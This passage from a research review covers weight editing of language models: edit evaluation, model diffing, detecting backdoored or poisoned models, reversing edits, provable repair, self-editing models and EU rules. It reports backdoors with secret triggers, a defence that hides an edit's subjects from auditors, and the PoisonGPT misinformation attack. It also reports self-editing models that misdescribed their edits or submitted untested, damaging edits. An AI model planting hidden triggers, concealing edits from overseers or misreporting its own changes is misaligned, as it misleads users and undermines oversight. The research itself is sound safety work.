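The table shows results after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

| Model | Edits that succeed (%) | Similarity near the fact | Similarity on related text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.6 | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.6 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-J | 99.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the usual tests overestimate how well edits preserve other knowledge. They are probably right, but a low preservation score near the edited fact isn't always bad, because the points closest to the original prompt are much like rewordings of it, and a good edit should change the answer to those.

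The improvement to AlphaEdit proposed with EVK-Bench, which penalises KL divergence at such points, fits this objection. In Llama 3, it raised the score for neighbouring subjects from 77.2% to 80.0% but lowered the score for rewordings from 91.8% to 90.4%. A change in hidden states also may not change any answer, so EVK-Bench is better for comparing editing methods than for approving a particular edit.

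### Comparing two models without knowing what to look for

Model diffing is a search for any systematic difference between two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) argues that this can reveal "unknown unknowns", meaning behaviour that existing tests don't cover.

The simplest version compares only what the models write. Kempf's team gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. Another language model listed the differences between each pair of answers and grouped the ones that recurred, and the team checked these on 500 new prompts. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method correctly reported harmful advice, although this showed up in only 3.4% of the comparisons. It also correctly reported that the model's answers had become much shorter (68 tokens on average, down from 496). But it missed the planted behaviour in a model fine-tuned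 to assume its user was a woman, because the model never expressed that assumption in its answers.

Diff Mining, introduced by Kocher and colleagues, can find changes too small to affect the text a model writes. It needs the scores that the original and changed models give to every possible next token. A program runs both models on ordinary web text, lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and counts which ones recur. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes and commenting computer code, the list included "Cake", "culinary" and Chinese words for baking. In models with planted biases, the method pointed to more than a third of the biases in a single pass without anyone having to guess what to look for, though it missed most of them.

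Other methods compare hidden states. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trains a relative of the sparse autoencoder on both models at once and prioritises directions that differ between them. In ten test models with 1 to 9 billion weights, it found directions that caused the trained behaviour, such as false facts or emergent misalignment. But it only matched methods that need no autoencoder, so the extra work may not be worth it.

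Barez and colleagues point out that it's hard to tell whether a feature found in a changed model comes from the change. One remedy is to start with an autoencoder for the original model and retrain it in stages, changing the text and the model separately. After a weight edit, a program can list exactly which weights changed, but the list doesn't show what those weights do.

### Describing a change in words

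In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain how their own weights had changed. They fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each of which brought up a hidden topic only after a secret code. One version mentioned American basketball if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432", and otherwise answered normally.

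The team used 4,660 of these versions to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a changed model name its topic, and tested it on the other 100. Answers were scored from 1 to 5 for how closely the named topic matched the real one. The adapter for a four-billion-weight Qwen model scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly and 1.38 for guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character that never appeared in its training.

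But the method could not find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code, it failed on all 100 test versions in each of five models. They suspect that finding a trigger is inherently harder than finding the behavior it sets off, much as it's harder to find a program's password than to see what the program can print. The adapters also worked only for the kind of change they were trained on. The adapter for hidden topics scored 1.25 when asked about models trained on news stories. A checker would therefore have to know roughly what kind of change to expect. These changes were also made by fine-tuning, not by formulas such as ROME's.

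Models trained to explain activations have similar problems. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that these models often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and invented details when asked for specifics. On three tasks where they couldn't just paraphrase nearby text, they performed at or barely above chance. The paper recommends asking the same questions without supplying any activations. If the answers are just as good, the explaining model is relying on its own knowledge.

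### Can an AI spot a tampered model?

Goworek and colleagues at the Turing Institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra could recognise a tampered language model by reading its weights as plain text, without running any code. In each trial, Astra had to choose the bad model or adapter from a pair.

| What was wrong | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Poisoned data throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Poisoned data in extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
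| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 |

The last row gives results at two levels of reasoning effort, and both are consistent with guessing. So is 7 out of 10, since random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. Guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 only 1% of the time, so that result is better evidence of a real ability, though the trials weren't fully independent because they reused the same four adapters.

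The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the team trained that poisoned model separately from the clean one, so the two differed in many ways. In the harder case, the poisoned model was the clean one with a little extra training.

Astra never found a trigger or correctly described what a tampered model would do. The poisoned models wrote gibberish whenever their input contained a certain keyword. In the model poisoned throughout training, Astra mistook some rarely used tokens with unusual weights for the trigger, but the gibberish probably caused those weights. Astra also wrongly concluded that the tampering made the other poisoned model stop early.

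A real check would be harder because nobody would say in advance that one of two models was bad, although the editing AI could make it easier by running code and the model itself. The results are preliminary and come from small models. For now, reading weights may help decide which model to examine more closely, but it isn't enough to approve one for use.

### What an edit reveals about itself

It is much easier to tell what an edit changed if it was made by a known formula. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that anyone with the weights from before and after such an edit can often work out which fact it changed.

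ROME adds (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, divided by a scalar, to the old weights. Multiplying this change by *C* cancels *C*⁻¹ and leaves a multiple of (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ, so every row is a multiple of *k*, the key of the edited subject. An attacker runs candidate names through the original model and looks for the one whose key points in the same direction as the rows. When MEMIT changes many facts at once, the rows are mixtures of their keys, and the number of independent rows shows how many facts it changed.

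The attack picked out 93% to 100% of the edited subjects on average from a list of candidates that included them. The rate depended on the model, the method and the number of edits. The attack does not need the editor's exact *C*, since an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well against MEMIT.

To find the edited prompt, the attacker can then rank candidate prompts by how much the model's uncertainty fell on each one, because an edit makes the model unusually confident on the prompt used to make it. For MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the true prompt was among the top 20 guesses 94% to 99% of the time.

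This is a problem when an edit is meant to protect privacy. Suppose a developer edits a published model to remove Alice's phone number. Someone who still has the old version could learn from the edit that Alice's number was removed, then ask the old version for it.

Sun's team suggest that regulators could use the same attack to check that an edit does only what its developer claims. But they also designed a defence that hides the edited subjects by mixing the keys of unrelated subjects into the change. With 100 edited subjects, a perfect attack would give them an average rank of 50.5 among the candidates. For MEMIT, the defence raised the average rank from about 51 to 394, and 96% of edits still worked. Stronger versions of the defence damaged the edits.

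A dishonest developer could use the defence too, and the team proved that nobody can tell from the structure of the weight change alone whether it has been used. Finding only the declared subjects in an edit would therefore prove little if the developer had a reason to hide something, though an undeclared subject would still be good evidence of tampering.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) presents a method that infers the new answer, such as "Rome", from the edited weights alone. The paper reports high accuracy. This could help someone who downloads a model and has no earlier version to compare it with.

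### Undoing an edit

The safest way to undo an edit is to restore a saved copy of the original weights. Without one, an editor can make a second edit that puts the old fact back. Caddeo's team tried this with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning, and the model favoured the old answer again in about 99% of cases or more.

The reverse edit did not fully restore the rest of the model. Typical perplexity was 2% above its original level after fine-tuning and 8% above it after the reverse edit. Reverse edits also failed to repair the models that ROME had broken. Reversing the edit about Chicago lowered perplexity, averaged over the two models, from 1.4 million to 75,000, which still left them useless. Reversing one about a place called Arthur raised the average from about 28,000 to 18 million.

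A check on a reversed edit should measure how closely the model matches the original, because a high score can be misleading. After the reverse fine-tuning of GPT-J, the model favoured the correct answer on 99.3% of neighbouring prompts. The unedited GPT-J scores only about 84% in Liu's tests, so the reversal had not restored its original behaviour. The neighbouring subjects share their answer with the restored fact, so a model that had learned to favour "French" for everyone would score very well.

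*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes another way to restore the old answers without the original weights. The method splits the edited matrix into components by strength and leaves out the strongest, where the edit tends to be concentrated. This removes edits indiscriminately, which is a drawback if most were useful corrections. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses the harder problem of undoing chosen edits while keeping the others.

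## Can an edit come with a guarantee?

An edit can come with a mathematical guarantee, but so far only for small networks or narrow sets of inputs, and only for conditions that someone can write down exactly.

Testing alone can't guarantee that an edit has removed a skill everywhere in a continuous range of inputs. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) proved this in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* for any tester who sees only a network's outputs and follows a fixed procedure with a finite number of tests. In their demonstration, an edited network with two inputs passed 40,401 evenly spaced tests, but the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide between the test points.

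They built that network on purpose, but ordinary training also produced three such cases among 160 small networks. The proof doesn't cover methods that analyse the weights themselves, or random tests, which can still put an upper bound on how often failures occur.

### The smallest change that works

Provable repair looks for the smallest weight change that makes a network meet a stated condition on every input in a region:

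minimise ‖θ′ − θ‖, subject to *N*(*x*; θ′) being in *Q* for every *x* in *P*.

Here θ and θ′ are the old and new weights, *P* is the region of inputs, *N* is the network's output and *Q* is the set of allowed outputs.

Most of this work concerns piecewise-linear networks, whose units pass on positive numbers (the unit is "on") and replace negative ones with zero (the unit is "off"). As long as no unit switches, the output changes in a straight line as the input changes. Repair is hard because changing a weight changes the slope and can also switch units on or off.

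*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses two copies of the network so that an edit can't change which units are on. The original copy determines which units are on, and the edited copy uses those settings to compute the output. If the edit changes only one layer, the output changes in proportion to the weight changes, so each condition on the output becomes a linear inequality. Finding the smallest edit that satisfies these inequalities is then a linear programme, which standard software can solve efficiently. Changing two layers at once would multiply unknowns together, so the inequalities would no longer be linear.

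The region contains infinitely many inputs, but the program needs to check only a finite number. It divides the region into pieces so that no unit switches within a piece. If the corners of a piece meet the condition, so does every other input in that piece.

For example, take a single neuron *y* = ReLU(*wx* + *b*) with *w* = 1 and *b* = 0, and suppose *y* must stay between 0.9 and 1.5 for every *x* from 1 to 2. At present *y* = *x*, so the neuron breaks the condition whenever *x* is above 1.5. It is on throughout the region, so checking the two ends is enough:

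- at *x* = 1, 1 + Δ*w* + Δ*b* must be at least 0.9
- at *x* = 2, 2 + 2Δ*w* + Δ*b* must be at most 1.5

If size means |Δ*w*| + |Δ*b*|, the smallest solution is Δ*w* = −0.4 and Δ*b* = 0.3. The repaired neuron computes 0.6*x* + 0.3, which gives 0.9 at one end of the input range (*x* = 1) and 1.5 at the other (*x* = 2). Every input between them gives an output between 0.9 and 1.5.

The guarantee applies only inside the region. At *x* = 5, for example, the output falls from 5 to 3.3. Without the second copy, the repaired neuron would also switch on at *x* = −0.5 instead of 0. That is harmless here, but in a deep network it could disturb every later layer.

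### From aircraft to language models

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network with 13,350 weights that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. The network was known to violate a safety rule. In about 21 seconds, their method made it satisfy the rule at every point on ten flat slices through its five-dimensional input space. The repaired network also still handled all 5,466 other cases that it had handled correctly before, while fine-tuning caused errors on 650 of them.

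Only the last layer could be repaired. For each of the other layers, the method proved that no change to that layer alone would work in the two-copy network. Gradient descent can't provide such a proof. But the method could handle only one- or two-dimensional regions, so its guarantee didn't cover the rest of the input space. After the repair, 290 of the 5,466 known violations outside the ten slices remained.

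A guaranteed repair can be less useful than one without a guarantee. In another test, the team repaired a network that misread handwritten digits in fog. The best guaranteed repair raised accuracy on new foggy digits by 46 percentage points and lowered it on clear ones by 5.9. Fine-tuning with well-chosen settings gained 60 points and lost 3.2, though other settings did far more damage.

Later methods removed some of these limits. The method in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) doesn't need the second copy. It adds inequalities that keep each unit on or off, as required, at the points being checked. It still has to list the corners of the region, and there are 2^784 of them if each of an image's 784 pixels can vary separately.

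Tao and Thakur published *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* in 2024. Their method calculates bounds instead of listing corners. If *x* lies between 1 and 2, then *wx* can't exceed the larger of *w* and 2*w*, whatever value the program chooses for *w*. Both limits are linear in *w*, and the program carries such bounds from layer to layer. The bounds are somewhat loose, so the program may miss a repair, but any repair it returns is guaranteed. Their system, PREPARED, solved all 423 single-condition problems taken from a competition for verifying networks, while the better of two rival methods solved 185.

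Large models are much harder to edit with a guarantee. PREPARED can handle BERT, an older language model used here to classify sentiment, by editing only its last layers. Tao and Thakur's *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* describes ProGrad, a 2025 system that works on Llama 3 and Qwen 3. ProGrad can control how much each word contributes to the model's judgement of a sentence, but its guarantee applies only to the sentences chosen for the edit.

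A guarantee for listed inputs may not protect others, as Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *WARP*. They repaired BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, which misclassified sentences altered to fool them. The edit had to correct about 100 of these sentences and preserve the answers to 800 ordinary reviews, and it did both perfectly. DistilBERT's accuracy on other altered sentences rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews outside the list fell from 98.2% to 91.4%. WARP also guarantees that each corrected answer survives small disturbances to the numbers entering the edited layer, but a slight rewording could change those numbers by more than the guarantee covers.

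Faster computers may not be enough to close the gap. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the general problem of deciding whether changing at most *k* weights can make a network meet a condition on a whole region. It places this problem in classes that computer scientists believe contain harder problems than NP does, and conjectures that the problem is among the hardest in those classes.

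### Conditions nobody can write down

A proof also needs an exact statement of what the edit should do. Uddin's team could give one because they chose simple skills, such as detecting whether a text contains more opening quotation marks than closing ones. They proved that an edit to a tiny transformer removed one skill and preserved another for every possible sequence of tokens, even with a little noise added to the input.

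A more standard transformer, with two layers and 64 numbers in each hidden state, required looser bounds. The resulting proof guarantees removal for disturbances of up to 0.0091 to the numbers that represent the input. Replacing a single token changes those numbers by at least 2.94, about 324 times as much, so a proof about noise around one prompt doesn't extend to a different prompt.

A dangerous ability has no comparable definition. A program can count quotation marks, but nobody has a formula that decides whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that without such a formula, their method can't certify that a real harm has been removed. The lack of a formula seems a more basic obstacle than model size, because better solvers wouldn't remove it.

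One way to avoid having to define a skill is to bound how much a model's outputs change. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) produces such certificates for replicas of a transformer's layers and outlines how to extend them to edits. But the certificates cover only the prompts examined, and Uddin's team point out that an edit can change the outputs a lot without removing the unwanted skill, or change them only slightly and still damage other skills.

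### Checking networks that an AI wrote

Exact conditions are easier to state for a network that controls something in a simulated world. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write the weights of small control networks. A program called Storm then calculated the probability that each network would meet a stated requirement.

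Storm, a model checker, needs a complete description of the simulated world, including the probability of each outcome of each action. Once the network's weights are fixed, so is its action in every state. The probability of success from a state is then the average of the success probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is. Suppose an action leads to the goal, to a hole or back to the same place, each with probability 1/3. The probability of success *p* satisfies *p* = 1/3 + *p*/3, so it is 1/2. Storm solves equations like this for all the states together instead of estimating the probabilities from sample runs.

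All 18 networks in the main experiment reached the best possible probability before the language models received any feedback from Storm. That probability was 82.2% in a game about crossing slippery ice, because even perfect play sometimes ends in a hole.

A harder task involved a taxi that had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger when it had less than four units of fuel. One network written by DeepSeek met this requirement with certainty. DeepSeek then edited it to agree more often with a list of the best actions in each state. Agreement rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the edited network met the requirement with probability zero. High agreement did not ensure success because the list included many states that the taxi never reaches, and a single wrong action on its actual route can be enough to break the rule. After seeing Storm's result, DeepSeek fixed the network in one attempt.

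The guarantee also covered only what had been checked. Six networks were certain to complete two taxi jobs, but when Gross checked them on three jobs, two of the six networks had no chance of finishing.

These worlds had at most 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units. The proof also concerns the simulated world, which may differ from the real one. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* describes a more practical check on steering networks with 253 weights, written or repaired by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable. The study analysed the networks with control theory, using a simplified linear model of the tractor and its steering, and then tested them on a real tractor. The networks steered it without human intervention, about as accurately as a standard controller. This is better evidence about the actual machine, but it doesn't cover every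 situation the tractor could meet.

### Models built to be read

Developers can also get certainty by building a model so simple that anyone can calculate what an edit will do. A generalised additive model predicts a patient's risk by adding up separate contributions:

score = β + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(blood pressure) + …, and risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score)).

Each *f* is a curve that a person can look at. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Zijie Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a tool for redrawing these curves on a screen. Doctors used it to examine and correct models that predict risk from pneumonia and sepsis, and seven data scientists also tried it.

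In a well-known earlier case, a pneumonia model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, probably because hospitals gave patients with asthma more intensive care. Suppose asthma subtracts 0.5 from the score and a doctor changes this to zero. The score of every patient with asthma rises by exactly 0.5, and nobody else's changes. A patient whose score was −2.5 now has −2, and the predicted risk rises from 7.6% to 11.9%. The edit's effect is fully visible because the model only adds the contributions together, with no later layer that could alter the effect.

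Deciding whether the edit is a good idea still takes medical judgement. The corrected model may even fit the hospital's records less well, since patients with asthma did die less often. Models built as a sum of simple curves also can't generate text.

Concept-bottleneck models bring some of this readability to language. They pass information through a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept, such as a negative tone, and compute the answer from those units. An editor can change a concept's value or its weight in the answer and calculate the immediate effect. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these models classify text about as well as ordinary ones. Writing text requires far more than a list of named concepts, so the version that generates text also has unnamed units. Editing the named units guarantees nothing about what passes through the unnamed ones.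 The part that recognises the concepts is an ordinary network and can make mistakes.

In November 2025, OpenAI published work on weight-sparse transformers, which it trained with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. Each unit then connects to only a few others, so researchers can trace the small circuit behind a simple task, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An editor can cut a connection in that circuit and see which later units lose their input. This makes side effects easier to trace, but it doesn't prove there are none, because other tasks may use the same units.

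OpenAI found that making the weights sparser made models easier to read but also less capable. This trade-off improved in larger models, but it was still hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even the small Qwen model that Astra repaired has about 800 million weights.

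## What are the risks when editing becomes cheap and automatic?

The most immediate risk of cheap, automatic editing is that people and programs will change models faster than anyone can check them. Some of Claude's repair sessions cost less than four dollars. A model that kept improving itself beyond human control would be far more dangerous, but experiments so far show little sign of that. Editing also makes it easier to tamper with a model that other people will download. European rules rarely treat a model with a small edit as a new model.

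### Models that edit themselves

In most experiments with AI editors, a strong model changed a much weaker one. Fan and colleagues instead had Qwen3.5 models edit themselves, testing the 27B version and three smaller ones. In each session, a model could run Python code on its weights up to 200 times. It could also run itself up to 20 times to answer practice problems or examine its hidden states.

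| Model | Edit to its own weights | Accuracy of a damaged copy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4B | Withdrew every edit | 0% |
| 9B | Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% | 0% |
| 27B | Best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% | 33.0% |

The 27B model's best edit added 0.5 to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a running summary of earlier text, and the bias affects how quickly they forget it. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit, so it too probably removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical skill.

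The 27B model was also fairly good at rejecting its own bad edits. It submitted an edit in only three of the first eight sessions that tested edits on reserved problems. Besides the best edit, one other produced a significant gain, of 4.0 percentage points.

The model used only written mathematics problems to find a repair for a damaged copy of itself, but the repair also raised the copy's accuracy on six image tests from 7.3% to 70.2%, about 83% of the undamaged model's score. However, the undamaged model diagnosed the damage. A model with the same damage in its own weights couldn't have done so, because the damaged copy could barely answer anything.

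The smaller models, 4B and 9B, mostly worked by trial and error, adding random noise to parts of their weights and trying again when a test went badly. The 9B model then submitted an edit that left it unable to solve any of the held-out problems. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not show any loss.

Fan's team conclude that a model's ability to edit itself emerges with scale. That may be right, but the evidence from each smaller model is a single completed session of editing itself. An even smaller model has also improved itself when a program selected its edits.

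### Improving without understanding

In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that Astra repaired, edits its own weights in a loop. The model receives a list of 318 groups of weights and picks one or two. It then gets some of their values and a few statistics, such as averages, and proposes a change. A separate program applies the change to a copy of the model and tests the copy on two batches of practice questions. If the copy solves more questions in total and does no worse on either batch, it replaces the model and proposes the next edit.

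In the best results, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. One edited model scored 24.2% on MATH-500 although it differed from the original in only 16 numbers, which control how quickly the first layer discards information from earlier text. Nearly all the newly correct answers were to problems that the original model had never finished answering.

The model showed little understanding of its edits. When the list followed the order of the layers, 62% of the model's usable edits went to the first layer, which has only 4.4% of the entries. In the proposal behind a 61.0% score on GSM8K, the model described its edit as undoing a mistaken multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied the weights by that number again. Another explanation consisted only of the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from an answer to a practice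 question.

Random edits did surprisingly well in the same loop. In the version with a shuffled list, the best model from random search scored 32.8% on GSM8K, against 31.9% for the best self-edited model. The small model's own edits did better on MATH-500, reaching 17.3%. Random search found no improvement there with the same number of tries, and reached 13.6% with about 70% more tries.

The improvement therefore depended heavily on the selection program, which used the correct answers to the practice questions. This helps explain why a 0.8B model improved itself while Fan's 2B model, left to manage its own session, never made an edit. With a good selection program, a weak editor can get further than a somewhat stronger one working alone, so developers shouldn't assume that only the most capable models can edit themselves.

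### Could the process run away?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system makes itself better at improving itself, then uses the new ability to make the next improvement. The press discussed this possibility soon after the first repairs. Hindustan Times reported speculation about a runaway process, but cautioned that the repaired models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, has called this kind of work reckless.

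Whether such a process runs away depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first edit brings a gain *g*, and each later edit brings *r* times as much as the previous one. If *r* is below 1, the total can never exceed

*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + … = *g* / (1 − *r*).

With a first gain of 6 points and *r* = 0.5, repeated editing would add at most 12 points. If *r* stays at 1 or above, the formula has no limit. (Test scores stop at 100%, so a real measure would have to track ability on harder and harder tasks.)

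Fan's results don't measure *r*, although the paper says that the model keeps getting better over its first eight sessions. Every session started from the original weights, and the original model did the editing, so no improved model ever edited itself. The eight sessions were separate attempts, and the rising accuracy came from keeping the latest edit that the model submitted.

Ling's experiment is a better test because each accepted edit also changed the editor. As a control, the team kept the editor at its original weights and edited only the copy that solved problems. On average, this worked about as well as letting the editor change, so the accepted edits did not make the model a noticeably better editor.

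Longer runs mostly stalled, though a few lucky ones kept improving. Among the runs the team had chosen in advance to see what an ordinary run achieves, one gained three points on MATH-500 after eight more rounds, one ended where it started, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%. This fits the explanation that the edits removed a fault, because a model that already finishes most of its answers has less to gain from stopping its loops.

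Goworek and colleagues at the Turing Institute give cost as a different reason for doubt. They point out that running a leading model as an agent to build a network's weights might cost more than training the network from scratch, which would probably undermine hopes of recursive self-improvement through editing. The argument is strong for writing whole networks but weaker for repairing existing ones. Each session behind the 27B model's largest gains ran in a few hours on one graphics processor, and the edited model costs no more to run afterwards. Prices also tend to fall, so cost doesn't seem like a reliable barrier.

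The better reason for doubt is that nobody has shown that an edit can make a model better at editing. An experiment could test this by giving the original and self-edited models the same set of unfamiliar faulty networks to repair. If the edited model did clearly better, and its next edit to itself widened the gap, the worry about a runaway process would be much more serious. Fan's comparison of sizes is a reason to run these tests on stronger models, because both studies used models far weaker than the best ones.

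### More edits than anyone can check

Automatic editing can do harm without any runaway process, because a program that tries many edits will accept some bad ones by luck. If a test passes a useless edit 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 useless edits passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

In Ling's experiment, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate questions when the practice batches were small. Batches four times as large reduced this share, but it was still a third on mathematics problems from the MATH collection.

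Ling and colleagues also warn that self-editing may introduce behaviours that a mathematics test doesn't measure. An automatic editor rewarded only for correct answers would not be penalised for an edit that also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Steering for ordinary traits has already weakened refusals by accident, and an editor that tries hundreds of changes could easily do the same.

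Fan's team hope that a deployed model could one day edit itself between tasks, and that anyone who can describe a problem could ask for a fix. They want every edited model to be tested for safety as well as for the task, and a person to approve it before use. They also point out that each edit is a short program, which people can read, compare with others and undo.

This is sensible advice, but it is harder to follow when editing is easy. If 1,000 customers each had a model that edited itself once a day, reviewers would have 1,000 new versions to check every day. They would probably start approving edits without examining them, or let another AI system review them. A developer could avoid much of this by limiting how often a model may change and having all customers share the same few tested versions.

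### The PoisonGPT demonstration

People can also edit a model to mislead its users. In 2023 Mithril Security, a French start-up, released an altered copy of the open model GPT-J that named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. According to Silicon.fr's *PoisonGPT*, the company made the change with ROME. The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

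Mithril put the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", which is missing the "h" in EleutherAI, the real developer of GPT-J. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking its rules on deceptive content.

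Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew it had been altered and wanted to study it. Huynh thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in a real product. Brigitte Tousignant of Hugging Face agreed that people need to know where models come from, but described Mithril's framing as an advertisement. Mithril was selling a way to prove which data had trained a model. Tousignant said Hugging Face already had procedures to limit the reach of such a model.

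The demonstration did little harm, and Mithril admitted that the misspelled name was easy to spot. The small difference on ToxiGen isn't surprising, since a test of toxic language wouldn't cover who landed on the Moon. A good benchmark score therefore can't show that a downloaded model is unaltered.

Someone who has a trusted copy can do better by comparing checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a whole file, and in practice it changes if even one weight changes. A mismatch shows that somebody altered the file, but not what the alteration does. Comparing checksums also doesn't help if the first published version was already altered.

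AI editors can also plant hidden behaviour in a model. Astra, reading weights as text, never found the trigger in a tampered model. Users are therefore better off getting models from a source they trust than hoping to detect tampering afterwards.

### When does an edited model count as new?

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document it. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. If the model may pose systemic risks, such as serious risks to public safety, the provider must also evaluate it and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model may pose such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

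A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the company only has to document what it changed and any new training data. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives a substitute threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and the company can't estimate the original's training compute.

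A direct edit uses very little compute by comparison. The basic version of Fan's experiment allows 20 runs of up to 512 answers, each up to 16,384 tokens long, or at most about 168 million tokens. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so the 27B model would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations to write them. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose from 10²³ training operations, so the threshold for the smallest such model is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²². Even if all the test runs counted as training, the session would use less than 1/3,000 of that threshold.

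The threshold is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, where more computing usually means a bigger change, and it spares small developers a lot of paperwork. It works badly for edits because their effect depends little on how much computing they use. Ling's team more than tripled a model's score on a mathematics test by changing 16 numbers, and the 9B model destroyed its own abilities in one session.

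The threshold of a third of the training compute is only a rule of thumb, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The main question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This interpretation comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. A small edit that removed a model's safeguards could therefore still make the editor a provider, even though a developer who checked only the compute threshold would not expect it.

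Different rules apply when the original developer makes the edit. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original provider later does to a model is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date and manage any systemic risks. But without a new model to prompt a fresh review, much depends on the company's own procedures.

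A company may not avoid the rules by keeping an edited model in-house. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if, for example, a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for a service to others. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

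### Judging an edit by what it changes

The Act already has a test that suits edits better, but it applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not to general-purpose models. A change to such a system is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The amount of computing doesn't matter, so a tiny edit could count. However, Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the EU has postponed the obligations for uses such as employment and education until 2 December 2027.

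In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider how to apply a similar idea to general-purpose models. Regulators could measure the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. They could also use something easier to measure, such as the amount of computing or data used, once experiments had shown that it predicts changes in behaviour.

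For direct edits, measuring behaviour is clearly better, because the amount of computing used predicts so little. Measuring behaviour also takes more resources, and someone has to decide how much change is too much, which the study leaves to policymakers. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that developers generally can't guarantee the effects of fine-tuning, or of most knowledge editing and unlearning, before they make the change. A company therefore has to test the edited model and can't get a single approval in advance for all the edits it might make later.

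Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, providers describe in a Safety and Security Framework who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The framework could also name who may edit a released model and who must approve the result. This matters more with an automatic editor, because no person chooses the change and it may be unclear who should answer for it.

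A company could also use a simple trigger for review, the checksum of the weights file, which changes whenever the weights do. It could refuse to run a version with an unfamiliar checksum until that version had passed the same safety tests as the last one. This would cover both a new training run and a 16-number edit, but it would miss steering, which leaves the weights unchanged.
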